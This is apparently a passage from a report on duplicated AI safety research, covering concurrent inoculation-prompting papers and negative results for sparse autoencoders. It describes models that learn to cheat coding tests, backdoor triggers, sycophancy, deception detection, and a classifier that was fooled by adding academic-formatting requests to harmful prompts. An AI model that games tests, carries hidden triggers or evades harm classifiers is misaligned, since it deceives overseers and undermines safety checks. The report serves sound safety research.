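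Some repetition is also hidden because a group changes course. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that lost a race after their initial experiments but before depositing a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost later, and they tended to broaden their projects and write more about what the protein did, so the final paper no longer looked like a repeat. A fellow on a 12-week programme who sees the same idea appear in week eight may switch topics and leave no paper on the first one.

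Counting papers labelled concurrent can also overstate how often groups unknowingly repeat each other's work, because the groups may have talked at a conference or shared a mentor, and one may have gone ahead knowing about the other. Wang and colleagues had read Soligo and colleagues' work by the time they published, and they cited it in support of their own hypothesis. This doesn't cast doubt on their account, but it shows that readers can learn little from the label about what each group knew and when.

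Authors also have a reason to stress their independence, because it protects their share of the credit. Hill and Stein estimated that in structural biology, the losing paper in a race still gets 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations.

If 10 of the 40 visible pairs in the example came from groups that already knew about each other, the count would overstate unknowing repetition among published successes by a third. It would still be much too low overall, because it would miss nearly all 50 repeated failures. With fewer repeated failures, it could be too high overall. Groups that talk to each other may well warn each other off bad ideas. If so, repeated failures would mostly involve people outside those circles.

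### How could someone measure the rate?

A survey would be the easiest way to start measuring this. It could ask researchers whether, for each of the last three projects they finished or dropped, they later learned that another group had already done the same thing. Including dropped projects would capture some failures, but the survey would miss cases where two groups failed at the same idea and told no one, because neither would know about the other.

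Someone would have to compare the groups' internal records to find those cases. A trusted third party could ask each group to log every project when it starts, with the question, method, models and date. When the project ends, the group would add the result and any similar work it had known about. Two readers who could not see the groups' names would then judge independently which projects addressed the same question. The dates and notes would help them separate unknowing repetition from replication, concurrent discovery and open competition.

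Scientists have long used confidential records of this kind to protect their claims. Hong and Walsh, drawing on Merton, recount that some submitted sealed manuscripts to learned societies to prove priority without helping their rivals. Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn as an anagram. The hidden period at the Protein Data Bank has the same effect, and it allowed Hill and Stein to find races that the teams didn't know about.

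The comparison would not have to be enormous. If the 600 researchers in the headcount spent all their time on attempts that took three researcher-months each, they would make 2,400 attempts a year. The share of those attempts that overlapped with others would be roughly 1.4 per cent if there were 12 widely repeated failures a year, as in the earlier arithmetic, and 7 per cent if there were 60.

Checking 400 randomly chosen attempts against the full set of logs would be enough to distinguish these two situations. The 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.3 to 2.6 per cent in the first and from about 5 to 10 per cent in the second. In practice, the readers would need a somewhat larger sample, because overlapping attempts come in clusters. They would also need wide participation, because if the logs covered only half of all projects, they would show on average only half of each included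 project's overlaps.

Deciding what counts as the same question would be harder than the statistics. The Protein Data Bank groups structures automatically by molecular similarity, but safety research has no equivalent. Two readers might disagree about whether lie detectors trained on different models are one project or two, so the study would have to report how often they disagreed. Researchers may also not log ideas they try for only a week. Companies, which have the most to hide from each other, would have to let an outsider read about their unfinished work.

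An organisation that already receives many research plans could try a smaller version. MATS sees its fellows' projects, and a large funder sees applications from many groups. Either could look for matching plans from past years and ask the people involved what happened. This would miss most work inside companies, but it would include failures as well as successes, because people write plans before they know the result.

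## How did several groups come to develop inoculation prompting at the same time?

In early October 2025, two groups published the same training technique on the same day, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). The groups had started separately, found out about each other late in the research, and agreed on the name and the release date.

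### How the technique works

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to write code, but the solutions in the training examples are written only to pass the tests. One example asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers and gives a single test, with the inputs 2, 3 and 4 and the correct answer 9. The solution returns 9 whatever the input. A model trained on many such examples learns to cheat in this way.

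Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the solutions. Each training prompt asks for code that passes the given test and fails on everything else. After training, the developer uses ordinary prompts. The model then cheats less than one trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts, and it has still learned something about writing code.

Both groups proposed the same explanation. Training changes a model only to the extent that its answers differ from the examples. A model that already cheats when asked has little to learn from examples of cheating. Without the request, it could match the examples only by becoming more inclined to cheat in general.

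Wichers and colleagues turned this into a rough formula:

rise in cheating on ordinary prompts = k × (a − b)

Here a is how often the training examples cheat, b is how often the model already cheats when asked to, before this training, and k is how well the effect of training carries over to prompts without the request. If the examples always cheat, the model already cheats 90 per cent of the time when asked, and k is 1, then training raises cheating on ordinary prompts by 10 percentage points. If a weaker request makes the model cheat only 20 per cent of the time, the rise is 80 points. In a small test with traits such as playfulness and brevity, k was consistently close to 1.

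The formula implies that the requests that best bring out the behaviour beforehand should also give the best protection. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how well requests did each of these in four comparisons. A fifth comparison, using a model not trained to follow instructions, didn't fit the formula. None of the requests made that model cheat beforehand, so the formula predicts no protection, yet the requests still protected it.

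Tan and colleagues tested the explanation differently. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt told it that it was Bob. They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish with the prompt "You are Bob". This prompt kept the model from learning Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did. In a similar experiment with German and a character called Alice, the prompt didn't work without the first stage. So at least some prompts work because of what the model has already learned to associate with them.

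### How independent were the groups?

Tan's team was based mainly at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit. Wichers's team worked through Anthropic's fellows programme, with co-authors from MATS, Redwood Research and Anthropic. The two papers have no authors in common. In the joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, the groups explained that they had learned of each other too late for a merger to make sense. They adopted the Tan group's name for the technique and released the papers together. The announcement gives no date for their first contact.

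About a week later, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues posted *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, which describes a related method for reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers. The model answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, then trains on those answers paired with a prompt that permits it. For example, it might answer under an instruction to be honest, then train on that answer as if the instruction had been to lie.

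All three papers describe the others' work as concurrent, but Azarbal's and Wichers's projects were not independent. Azarbal and Gillioz co-authored the Wichers paper and advised on its ideas and experiments. Wichers co-authored their paper, and the Wichers team adapted one of its datasets from earlier work by Azarbal. The three papers are therefore better counted as two discoveries. Tan's group also had some contact with the other researchers, since it thanks Samuel Marks, an adviser on the Wichers paper, for feedback. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether that contact came before or after the groups realised they were doing the same thing.

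Parts of the idea were already public. In a control experiment in the emergent misalignment paper of early 2025, by Betley and others, the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Training on the same code with that request did not make the model broadly misaligned. Tan and Niels Warncke, another member of the team, co-wrote that paper. Their new paper argues that the educational request had worked as an inoculation. Models trained this way still wrote insecure code, and a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) about teaching a cybersecurity class brought back some of the broad misalignment.

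In July 2025, Chen and others described preventative steering. They pushed a model's activations towards an unwanted trait during training and stopped afterwards, which left the model with less of the trait. Wichers and colleagues regard this as a version of inoculation that changes activations instead of prompts. According to Tan and colleagues, Chen's team had also found that a prompt-based version could in principle reduce problems such as hallucination. Henry Sleight co-wrote both the Chen and the Wichers papers.

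Each group therefore included someone who had worked on an earlier form of the idea, which probably explains much of the timing. This explanation is an inference from the author lists. Tan and colleagues present the educational experiment as something their technique explains, not as the source of the technique.

### What did the groups repeat?

The papers overlap much less in their experiments than in their central idea.

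| Unwanted behaviour | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tests | Trained on examples of mild cheating; inoculated models cheated much less on new coding problems | Trained on solutions that all cheated; with two of four prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training |
| Learning an unwanted trait along with a wanted one | Answers in capitalised Spanish; models inoculated against Spanish almost never used it | A smaller test with traits such as brevity and playfulness; worked for one pair and failed for another |
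| Broad misalignment after narrow training | One prompt greatly reduced it for three datasets | Not tested |
| Misbehaving when a hidden trigger appears | 6,000 insecure examples with a trigger and 6,000 secure ones without; worked if the prompt mentioned a trigger | Not tested |
| Picking up a liking for owls from lists of numbers | Choosing owls as favourite animal rose from 10 to 25 per cent without inoculation; prompts mentioning owls prevented this | Not tested |
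| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | Not tested | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer in maths | Not tested | Most prompts stating that the user was right reduced it |
| Toxic replies in online debates | Not tested | Four of five prompts reduced it compared with adding a safety instruction only after training |

The groups' experiments overlapped most on cheating on coding tests, but even there the training data differed. Tan's group mostly used GPT-4.1, a large commercial model, and put the request in the system prompt. Wichers's group used smaller open models and put the request in the user's message, because early tests suggested that using the system prompt harmed the model's abilities more. Tan's group wanted to know which traits they could keep a model from expressing, while Wichers's group concentrated on whether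 the model would still learn the intended skill.

The groups did repeat some checks. Both tried irrelevant prompts, such as an instruction not to write code in C#, and found that these generally gave much less protection. Both also tested whether inoculated models had become more willing to follow harmful requests. Tan's group saw a slight increase that was not statistically significant. Wichers's group saw one model become more compliant and others stay the same or become slightly less so. Neither group could have learned from its own models alone how much this side effect varies.

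Azarbal's project used the same collection of mild cheating tasks as Tan's group and the same set of Python problems as Wichers's. It also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Unlike the other two papers, it tested whether the idea would work when a model learns from its own answers.

### The disagreement over mixed data

Real training data usually contain both good and bad examples, and a developer may not know which are which. The simplest approach is to add the same request for bad behaviour to every example. In the comments on the joint announcement, an author from each team reported results from this approach, and they seemed to conflict.

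The author from Tan's group pointed to the hidden-trigger experiment, in which telling the model that it was malicious worked much less well than telling it that it was malicious only when an unusual token appeared. The author thought this was because the first statement was true of only half the data, and so expected inoculation to be much less effective whenever a dataset was even slightly mixed.

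The researcher from Wichers's group had seen different results. The team had trained on data in which half the solutions were correct and half cheated, and had asked for cheating on every example. All three requests the team tried on its main model worked well, and the trained model wrote better code than it had before training. The one request the team tried on a second model also worked. The researcher suggested follow-up experiments to resolve the conflict.

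The results may not conflict. In Tan's experiment, the trigger gave the model an easy way to tell the bad half of the data from the good half, and the test was whether the trigger still brought out misbehaviour. In the other experiment, the cheating solutions had no such marker, and the test used ordinary prompts. This explanation is a conjecture, and checking it would require trying both kinds of data on the same model.

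*Don't Inoculate Everything* (September 2026) later took up the practical problem by adding the request only to examples that show the unwanted trait. It gives the clean examples various other prompts, some neutral and some telling the model not to show the trait. This requires someone to sort the examples first, which the Wichers approach avoids.

In the same discussion, a reader worried that asking for cheating and then showing an honest solution would teach a model to ignore instructions. Wichers's group had checked this in only one training run, so it tested more models and added the results to its paper. Inoculation on clean data made a model worse at following instructions after training on online debates, but not after training on code.

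### A confound in both sets of results

A more serious problem affected both papers. Inoculation adds a fixed sentence to every training prompt and removes it for testing, and a model might tie everything it learns to that sentence, whatever the sentence means. Less cheating on ordinary prompts could then mean only that the model has learned to cheat when the sentence is present. It might also have learned the useful skill only in that context.

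Riché and Warncke (2026), two of Tan's co-authors, call this effect conditionalization. For *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, they re-ran or adapted seven setups, four based on their own group's paper and three on Wichers's. They compared ordinary inoculation with using an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that Venus is the only planet to spin clockwise, and with using many rewordings of the request, up to several thousand in some setups, so that the model could not rely on one fixed phrase.

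Irrelevant sentences noticeably weakened at least one trait in five of the seven setups. Ordinary inoculation weakened both the wanted and unwanted traits in six. The seventh, cheating on Python problems, was inconclusive because Riché and Warncke had trouble reproducing the original experiment. Rewording the request often restored the wanted trait, but usually brought back some of the unwanted one too. In the insecure-code setup, rewording removed all protection against broad misalignment.

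Riché and Warncke still think inoculation is mostly genuine when it works well. They could not say how much of the published effect came from the confound, and the share seemed to vary a lot between setups. Their evidence is limited because each data point came from a single training run and they used weaker models. In the online-debate setup, their untrained model scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness, versus about 0.08 in the original paper, so they were not testing quite the same thing.

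Azarbal and colleagues later found a related problem in their own experiment on lying, where random prompts had reduced deception about as well as carefully chosen ones. The apparent benefit came from the way they calculated the training updates, which had kept the model from changing much.

Other results suggest that the confound is only part of the explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. A strong request for the unwanted trait cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent, and such requests protected better than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the request was still present during testing, which conditionalization cannot easily explain.

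However, the unwanted behaviour can often still be triggered. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some system prompts brought it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against the effects of insecure code gave misaligned answers even under some harmless system prompts. In November 2026, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reported that prompts were more likely to revive a behaviour if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. That study covered only two behaviours and one family of models, and its evidence is correlational.

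One of Wichers's more encouraging results also looks weaker now. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the maths test so that models could not pass it with a shortcut. On the new test, inoculated models rarely both corrected the user's mistake and gave the right answer. The original test had mainly counted how often a model agreed with a wrong answer, and a model can stop agreeing without being able to correct the error.

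### How much effort could earlier contact have saved?

Earlier contact would probably have saved a modest amount of work. The groups say they learned of each other too late to merge, but they have not published start dates or hours worked, so any estimate of the saving is an inference from the papers.

Sharing work would most clearly have saved effort at the beginning, when both groups had to show that the idea worked, find suitable prompts and set up checks with irrelevant ones. Three of Wichers's co-authors built a proof of concept that Tan's group might have been able to provide. Most of the later experiments would still have been worth running, because only the groups' coding experiments were very similar.

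Suppose each project took 12 researcher-months, a quarter of which went to work the other group also did. Both numbers are guesses. Merging at the start would have saved at most three researcher-months, less the time needed to coordinate 18 authors. If half of each project overlapped, the saving would double to six. Merging halfway through would have saved much less, and readers would have lost some of the reassurance of seeing two separate teams get the technique to work with different models.

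If the groups had compared plans in the summer of 2025, they might have gained more from better experiments than from saved time. They could have tested the same mixed dataset on both sets of models. They could also have agreed to use the same irrelevant and reworded prompts, which might have exposed the confound before publication instead of four months later.

This is also speculative, because the groups did talk before publication and their disagreement over mixed data still came out only in the comments. They had agreed on a name and a release date, but evidently had not compared their results closely. The author who replied for Tan's group in the comments admitted to not having much context on the Wichers paper.

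## What did the negative results on sparse autoencoders show?

Several groups found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool, often did worse than simpler ones. Between October 2024 and March 2025, six teams, some with members in common, compared SAEs with other methods on practical tasks. Five found that SAEs did no better, and usually that they did worse. The sixth found that SAEs had a slight advantage.

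### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to interpret. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and that each concept has its own direction in the space of possible activations. The activations at any moment are then roughly the sum of a few of these directions. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for them.

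It has an encoder and a decoder:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the list of activations. The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix W₁, adds learned offsets b₁ and replaces any negative numbers with zero (the ReLU function). The result, h, gives the strength of each feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's learned direction by that feature's strength and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.

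An SAE has far more features than the activations it rewrites, but only a few features are active at once. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. These SAEs rewrote 2,304 activations using 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

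‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, the total strength of all m features multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and none would need to have a specific meaning.

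Suppose λ is 0.5, the reconstruction error is 4 and the feature strengths add up to 10. The sum is 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Activating one more feature with a strength of 2 adds 1 to the penalty. If this cuts the error from 4 to 2.5, the sum falls to 8.5 and training favours the extra feature. If it cuts the error only to 3.5, the sum rises to 9.5 and training discourages it.

Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, and JumpReLU SAEs ignore any feature whose activation is below a learned threshold. With every design, researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually by having a language model describe the text that activates it.

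### Why many groups had invested by 2024

Training an SAE takes no labelled examples, so the SAE might reveal something about a model that nobody had thought to look for. Early results were also encouraging. In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported extracting many interpretable features from Anthropic's one-layer model. It wasn't clear that this would work on a large model until May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

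OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 the same year. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so outside researchers could study SAEs without paying to train them. In a progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Much of the team also worked on better designs, including gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) later listed eight designs that had come out between October 2023 and December 2024.

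Nobody knew which concepts a language model uses, so researchers couldn't check an SAE's features against the right answer. Instead, they mostly compared designs by how accurately each one reconstructed activations with a given number of features. A design can improve on this measure without becoming more useful.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) reported a DeepMind team's test of whether SAEs are useful. The team reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make some practical task easier. For the test, the team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with nine billion parameters.

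The team expected SAEs to have an advantage when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. A linear probe uses all the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless training examples. A probe that can use only a few meaningful features has fewer chances to do this.

The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. The team added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply, to some of the harmful requests. It also included innocuous prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The out-of-distribution test used different datasets, two jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and new innocuous tasks such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples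 and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

Smith and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt as more harmful than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution data.

Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse out of distribution, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

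The SAEs may have performed poorly because DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text, which didn't include the model's own chat replies. The team therefore trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones by training them a little further on it. The two approaches worked about equally well. Fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the linear probe, and adding the probe's training prompts to the training data made no significant difference.

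The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs reduced the out-of-distribution drop to 0.039. The SAEs evidently discarded information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs did help the team debug its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions, so a probe could score well without detecting harm. The team removed this and similar differences, which also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison understates what the SAEs contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found comparable flaws in other datasets by looking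 at the text that a linear probe scored highest.

### What does the failure prove?

Smith and colleagues were unsure why the SAEs did badly at detecting harmful intent. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it might depend heavily on the labellers' judgement. In either case, even a perfect SAE could do badly. The SAEs might also have learned the right concepts poorly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. Or they might represent misleading cues just as clearly as real signs of harm, so that a probe with few features would be no more likely to use the real signs. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once, and was no longer confident that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

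One reader of the post objected that the task favoured linear probes because the labels reflected a human concept of harm, while an SAE might have found the slightly different concept the model used. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse.

The test also could not show whether SAEs help when linear probes struggle, because the linear probe here left almost no room for improvement. The result still counted against the claim that a few SAE features capture an important concept well enough to use.

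How much the negative results matter depends on what people had hoped SAEs would do. A researcher in the comments thought many had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. Those people had good reason to be disappointed. The researcher had always treated SAEs as a rough tool for grouping activations, and so had less to reconsider.

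### Tests where ordinary probes should struggle

Kantamneni and colleagues had already looked for the conditions that DeepMind's test lacked. In February 2025 they reported results on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. One question was whether a headline had run on the front page, and another was whether one statement logically implied a second. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

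They imitated a practitioner choosing between tools. They trained five standard kinds of classifier on the activations, from logistic regression (the usual linear probe) to small neural networks. For each dataset, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs were useful, adding them should have raised the average test score.

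With plenty of good data, the validation step picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because the probe that does best on validation data may do worse than others on test data. The team had expected SAEs to do worse here because they discard some information. The team then made the task harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | What the team changed | Result |
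|---|---|---|
| Little data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain from SAE probes |
| Unbalanced data | Between 5 and 95 per cent positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Different test data | Eight datasets with changes such as translated text or altered names | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

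A readable feature may not be reliable, as one failure shows. Using a dataset of texts labeled by whether they contained the phrase "living room", the team found a feature that seemed to detect the phrase. The feature scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French, because it responded to the English words and did not activate on the French ones at all.

Several apparent successes disappeared when the team improved the baseline. The team's first probes looked only at the last token of each text, and SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2 per cent of the time. The SAE win rate rose to 19.6 per cent when the team let SAE probes use the strongest value of each feature anywhere in the text, while the baselines still used only the last token. It dropped to 8.7 per cent once the team added a baseline that could also draw on the whole text.

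In a forum post about the paper, its first authors, Subhash and Josh, wrote that they kept finding promising results for SAEs that vanished whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. This disappointed them because they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. They also called the results "substantially more negative" than those in a post they had published a few months earlier. If they had stopped sooner, they would have added another weak positive result to the literature.

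The paper says there had been "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. It names only two, one on separating geographical facts and one on removing knowledge about bioweapons. Other groups may have hidden their failures, or few groups may have run such tests. Either way, someone choosing a method in 2024 would have found many papers on improving SAEs and very few comparing them with simpler methods.

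Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of improvements in reconstruction had led to little or no measurable improvement on this task.

### Steering, unlearning and deception

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods of steering, which means making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. Steering with an SAE involves pushing the model's activations along a feature's direction while it writes. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. Across 500 concepts, SAEs averaged 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894.

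The same study tested how well each method detected a concept. SAEs scored 0.695 by AUROC. The best method, which subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, scored 0.942. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature, instead of its existing description, the SAE score rose to 0.917. So poor descriptions accounted for most of the gap in detection. They do not explain the gap in steering as easily, because the features chosen with labelled examples steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, scoring 0.157.

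In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget dangerous biology. From 1,273 multiple-choice questions, they kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, which left 172 for one of the models. Setting biology features to zero did nothing. Forcing them to negative values removed much of the knowledge, but with side effects similar to or larger than those of an existing fine-tuning method. The sparse autoencoder method harmed unrelated exam answers more, but seemed to harm the model's predictions of ordinary web text less.

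Smith and colleagues also cite Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, which found that linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

The slight advantage for SAEs came from Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect prompts about bioweapons. On artificial test prompts, SAE features did about as well as the raw activations or slightly better, provided the classifier used each feature's strongest value anywhere in the prompt. On prompts written by people, the raw activations had a slight edge. The largest reported gain was on prompts the team had translated or encoded, where the features scored 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90.

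Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. Bricken and colleagues had taken the strongest value of each raw activation, as they had for each SAE feature, but this makes less sense for raw activations because a single one has no particular meaning. The same group had suggested that a more flexible way of combining tokens might help both methods. Kantamneni and colleagues built such a baseline, and it more than halved the SAE win rate on their own datasets. They had no access to Anthropic's data, so the original advantage may still be real for that task. Anthropic had also trained its SAEs on extra biology text, and most of the other tests had no equivalent.

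Anthropic's team, like DeepMind's, found the features useful for examining data. One feature responded to requests for academic formatting, which were common in the harmless examples. Adding such requests to 300 harmful prompts led both the SAE classifier and the one using raw activations to label almost all of them harmless.

### Would random features do as well?

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features, while the tests described so far examined whether SAEs are useful. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, mixing about 20 at a time and making some features far more common than others. They then trained SAEs of four designs and checked how many of the true features each one recovered.

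Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although their reconstructions captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. They found the most common features and missed nearly all the rest. TopK recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three recovered almost none. It would therefore be misleading to quote 9 per cent for SAEs in general, but the experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding most of the true features.

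Real language models have no known features to check against, so the team built handicapped SAEs for comparison. One version kept every feature's direction fixed at a random starting value, and another let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. If the standard tests of SAEs measure real learning, the handicapped SAEs should do much worse than ordinary ones.

These results are for one design on Gemma 2 2B. The probing test uses a single feature to detect a concept, and the editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, while leaving other facts alone.

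| Test | Fully trained | Directions near a random start | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variation explained) | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 |
| Probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 |
| Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 |

For both probing and editing, at least one random baseline comes close to the trained SAE. But it's a different baseline each time, so the table does not show that any one of them matches a trained SAE on everything. Across several models and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and on editing in 20 of 30.

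The version with limited movement is also less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones 0). A direction can obey this rule and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction unrelated to its starting point, so some real learning is possible. When the team tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637.

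Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves. That seems right. A good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses, so the earlier enthusiasm had less evidence behind it than it seemed to.

### The best evidence in favour

Some later work supports SAEs. OpenAI found its "toxic persona" feature, described earlier, through the kind of exploratory work that Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be good for, though another group got similar effects with a simpler method. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports success at unlearning with a method that fixes feature values only under certain conditions.

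The most direct reply to the steering results was *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026), which argued that Wu and colleagues had relied on bad descriptions of the features. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to users' topic tags on posts in eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, had done in the earlier study, but prompting was still better.

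This is a real improvement on 0.165, but Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier study, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on the new, simpler topics than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. They also kept only the features that matched a tag best, so their results show that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will contain a good feature for whatever concept someone needs. The matching also requires labelled text, and not needing labels was part of what made SAEs attractive.

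Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, 2026) also found that choosing the right features matters a great deal. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and developed a way to choose features by how much each one changes the model's next-word predictions. Choosing features this way raised steering scores by about 53 per cent over the best existing method.

They also found a correlation of only 0.298 between how interpretable an SAE's features were and how well those features steered. If you picked two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Among the features that steered best, the relationship disappeared. The hope that readable features would make SAEs useful seems to be mostly wrong for steering.

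### Did the teams know about each other?

Most of them did. Two of the other teams shared members with DeepMind's, and a third thanked a DeepMind researcher for advice.

| Test | Date | Task | Link to the DeepMind post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | October 2024 | Unlearning | Arthur Conmy co-wrote both |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2024 | Detecting bioweapons prompts | No shared authors; the post cites it |
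| Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | Steering and detection | No shared authors, but the paper thanks Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, for suggestions on choosing features |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | 113 classification tasks | Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both |
| Smith and colleagues | March 2025 | Detecting harmful intent | |

Farrell's and Kantamneni's projects both came out of MATS and had DeepMind researchers as senior co-authors, so DeepMind's team must have known about both before it published its own results. Kantamneni's team also knew about Anthropic's test and set out partly to replicate it. No team appears to have unknowingly repeated finished work, although the author lists don't show what Apollo or Anthropic knew during their experiments.

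One reason to trust the DeepMind result is that seven of the eight people who wrote the post had also written the paper on gated SAEs. They knew how to train SAEs well and had good reason to hope that they would work, so their failure should lower other people's expectations considerably.

It also makes the tests less independent. Four of the five in the table used SAEs from DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, at least for some experiments, so a weakness in those SAEs could have affected all four. Farrell's team partly guarded against this by also training its own SAEs, and Kantamneni's did so by repeating its main experiments with another group's SAEs for Llama. Anthropic's team, the one that found an advantage, used only its own SAEs.

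A rough calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose a generally useful tool would still lose half of such tests, because some tasks don't suit it, and a mostly useless one would lose 90 per cent. Someone who is 50 per cent confident that SAEs are generally useful should drop to 36 per cent after one loss, and to about 5 per cent after five independent losses, counting Apollo's. If the five count as only two independent tests because they share SAEs and authors, the figure is 24 per cent. Adding Anthropic's slight advantage to the five independent losses as a full win would raise the figure from 5 to 21 per cent, so the quality of Anthropic's baseline was worth checking.

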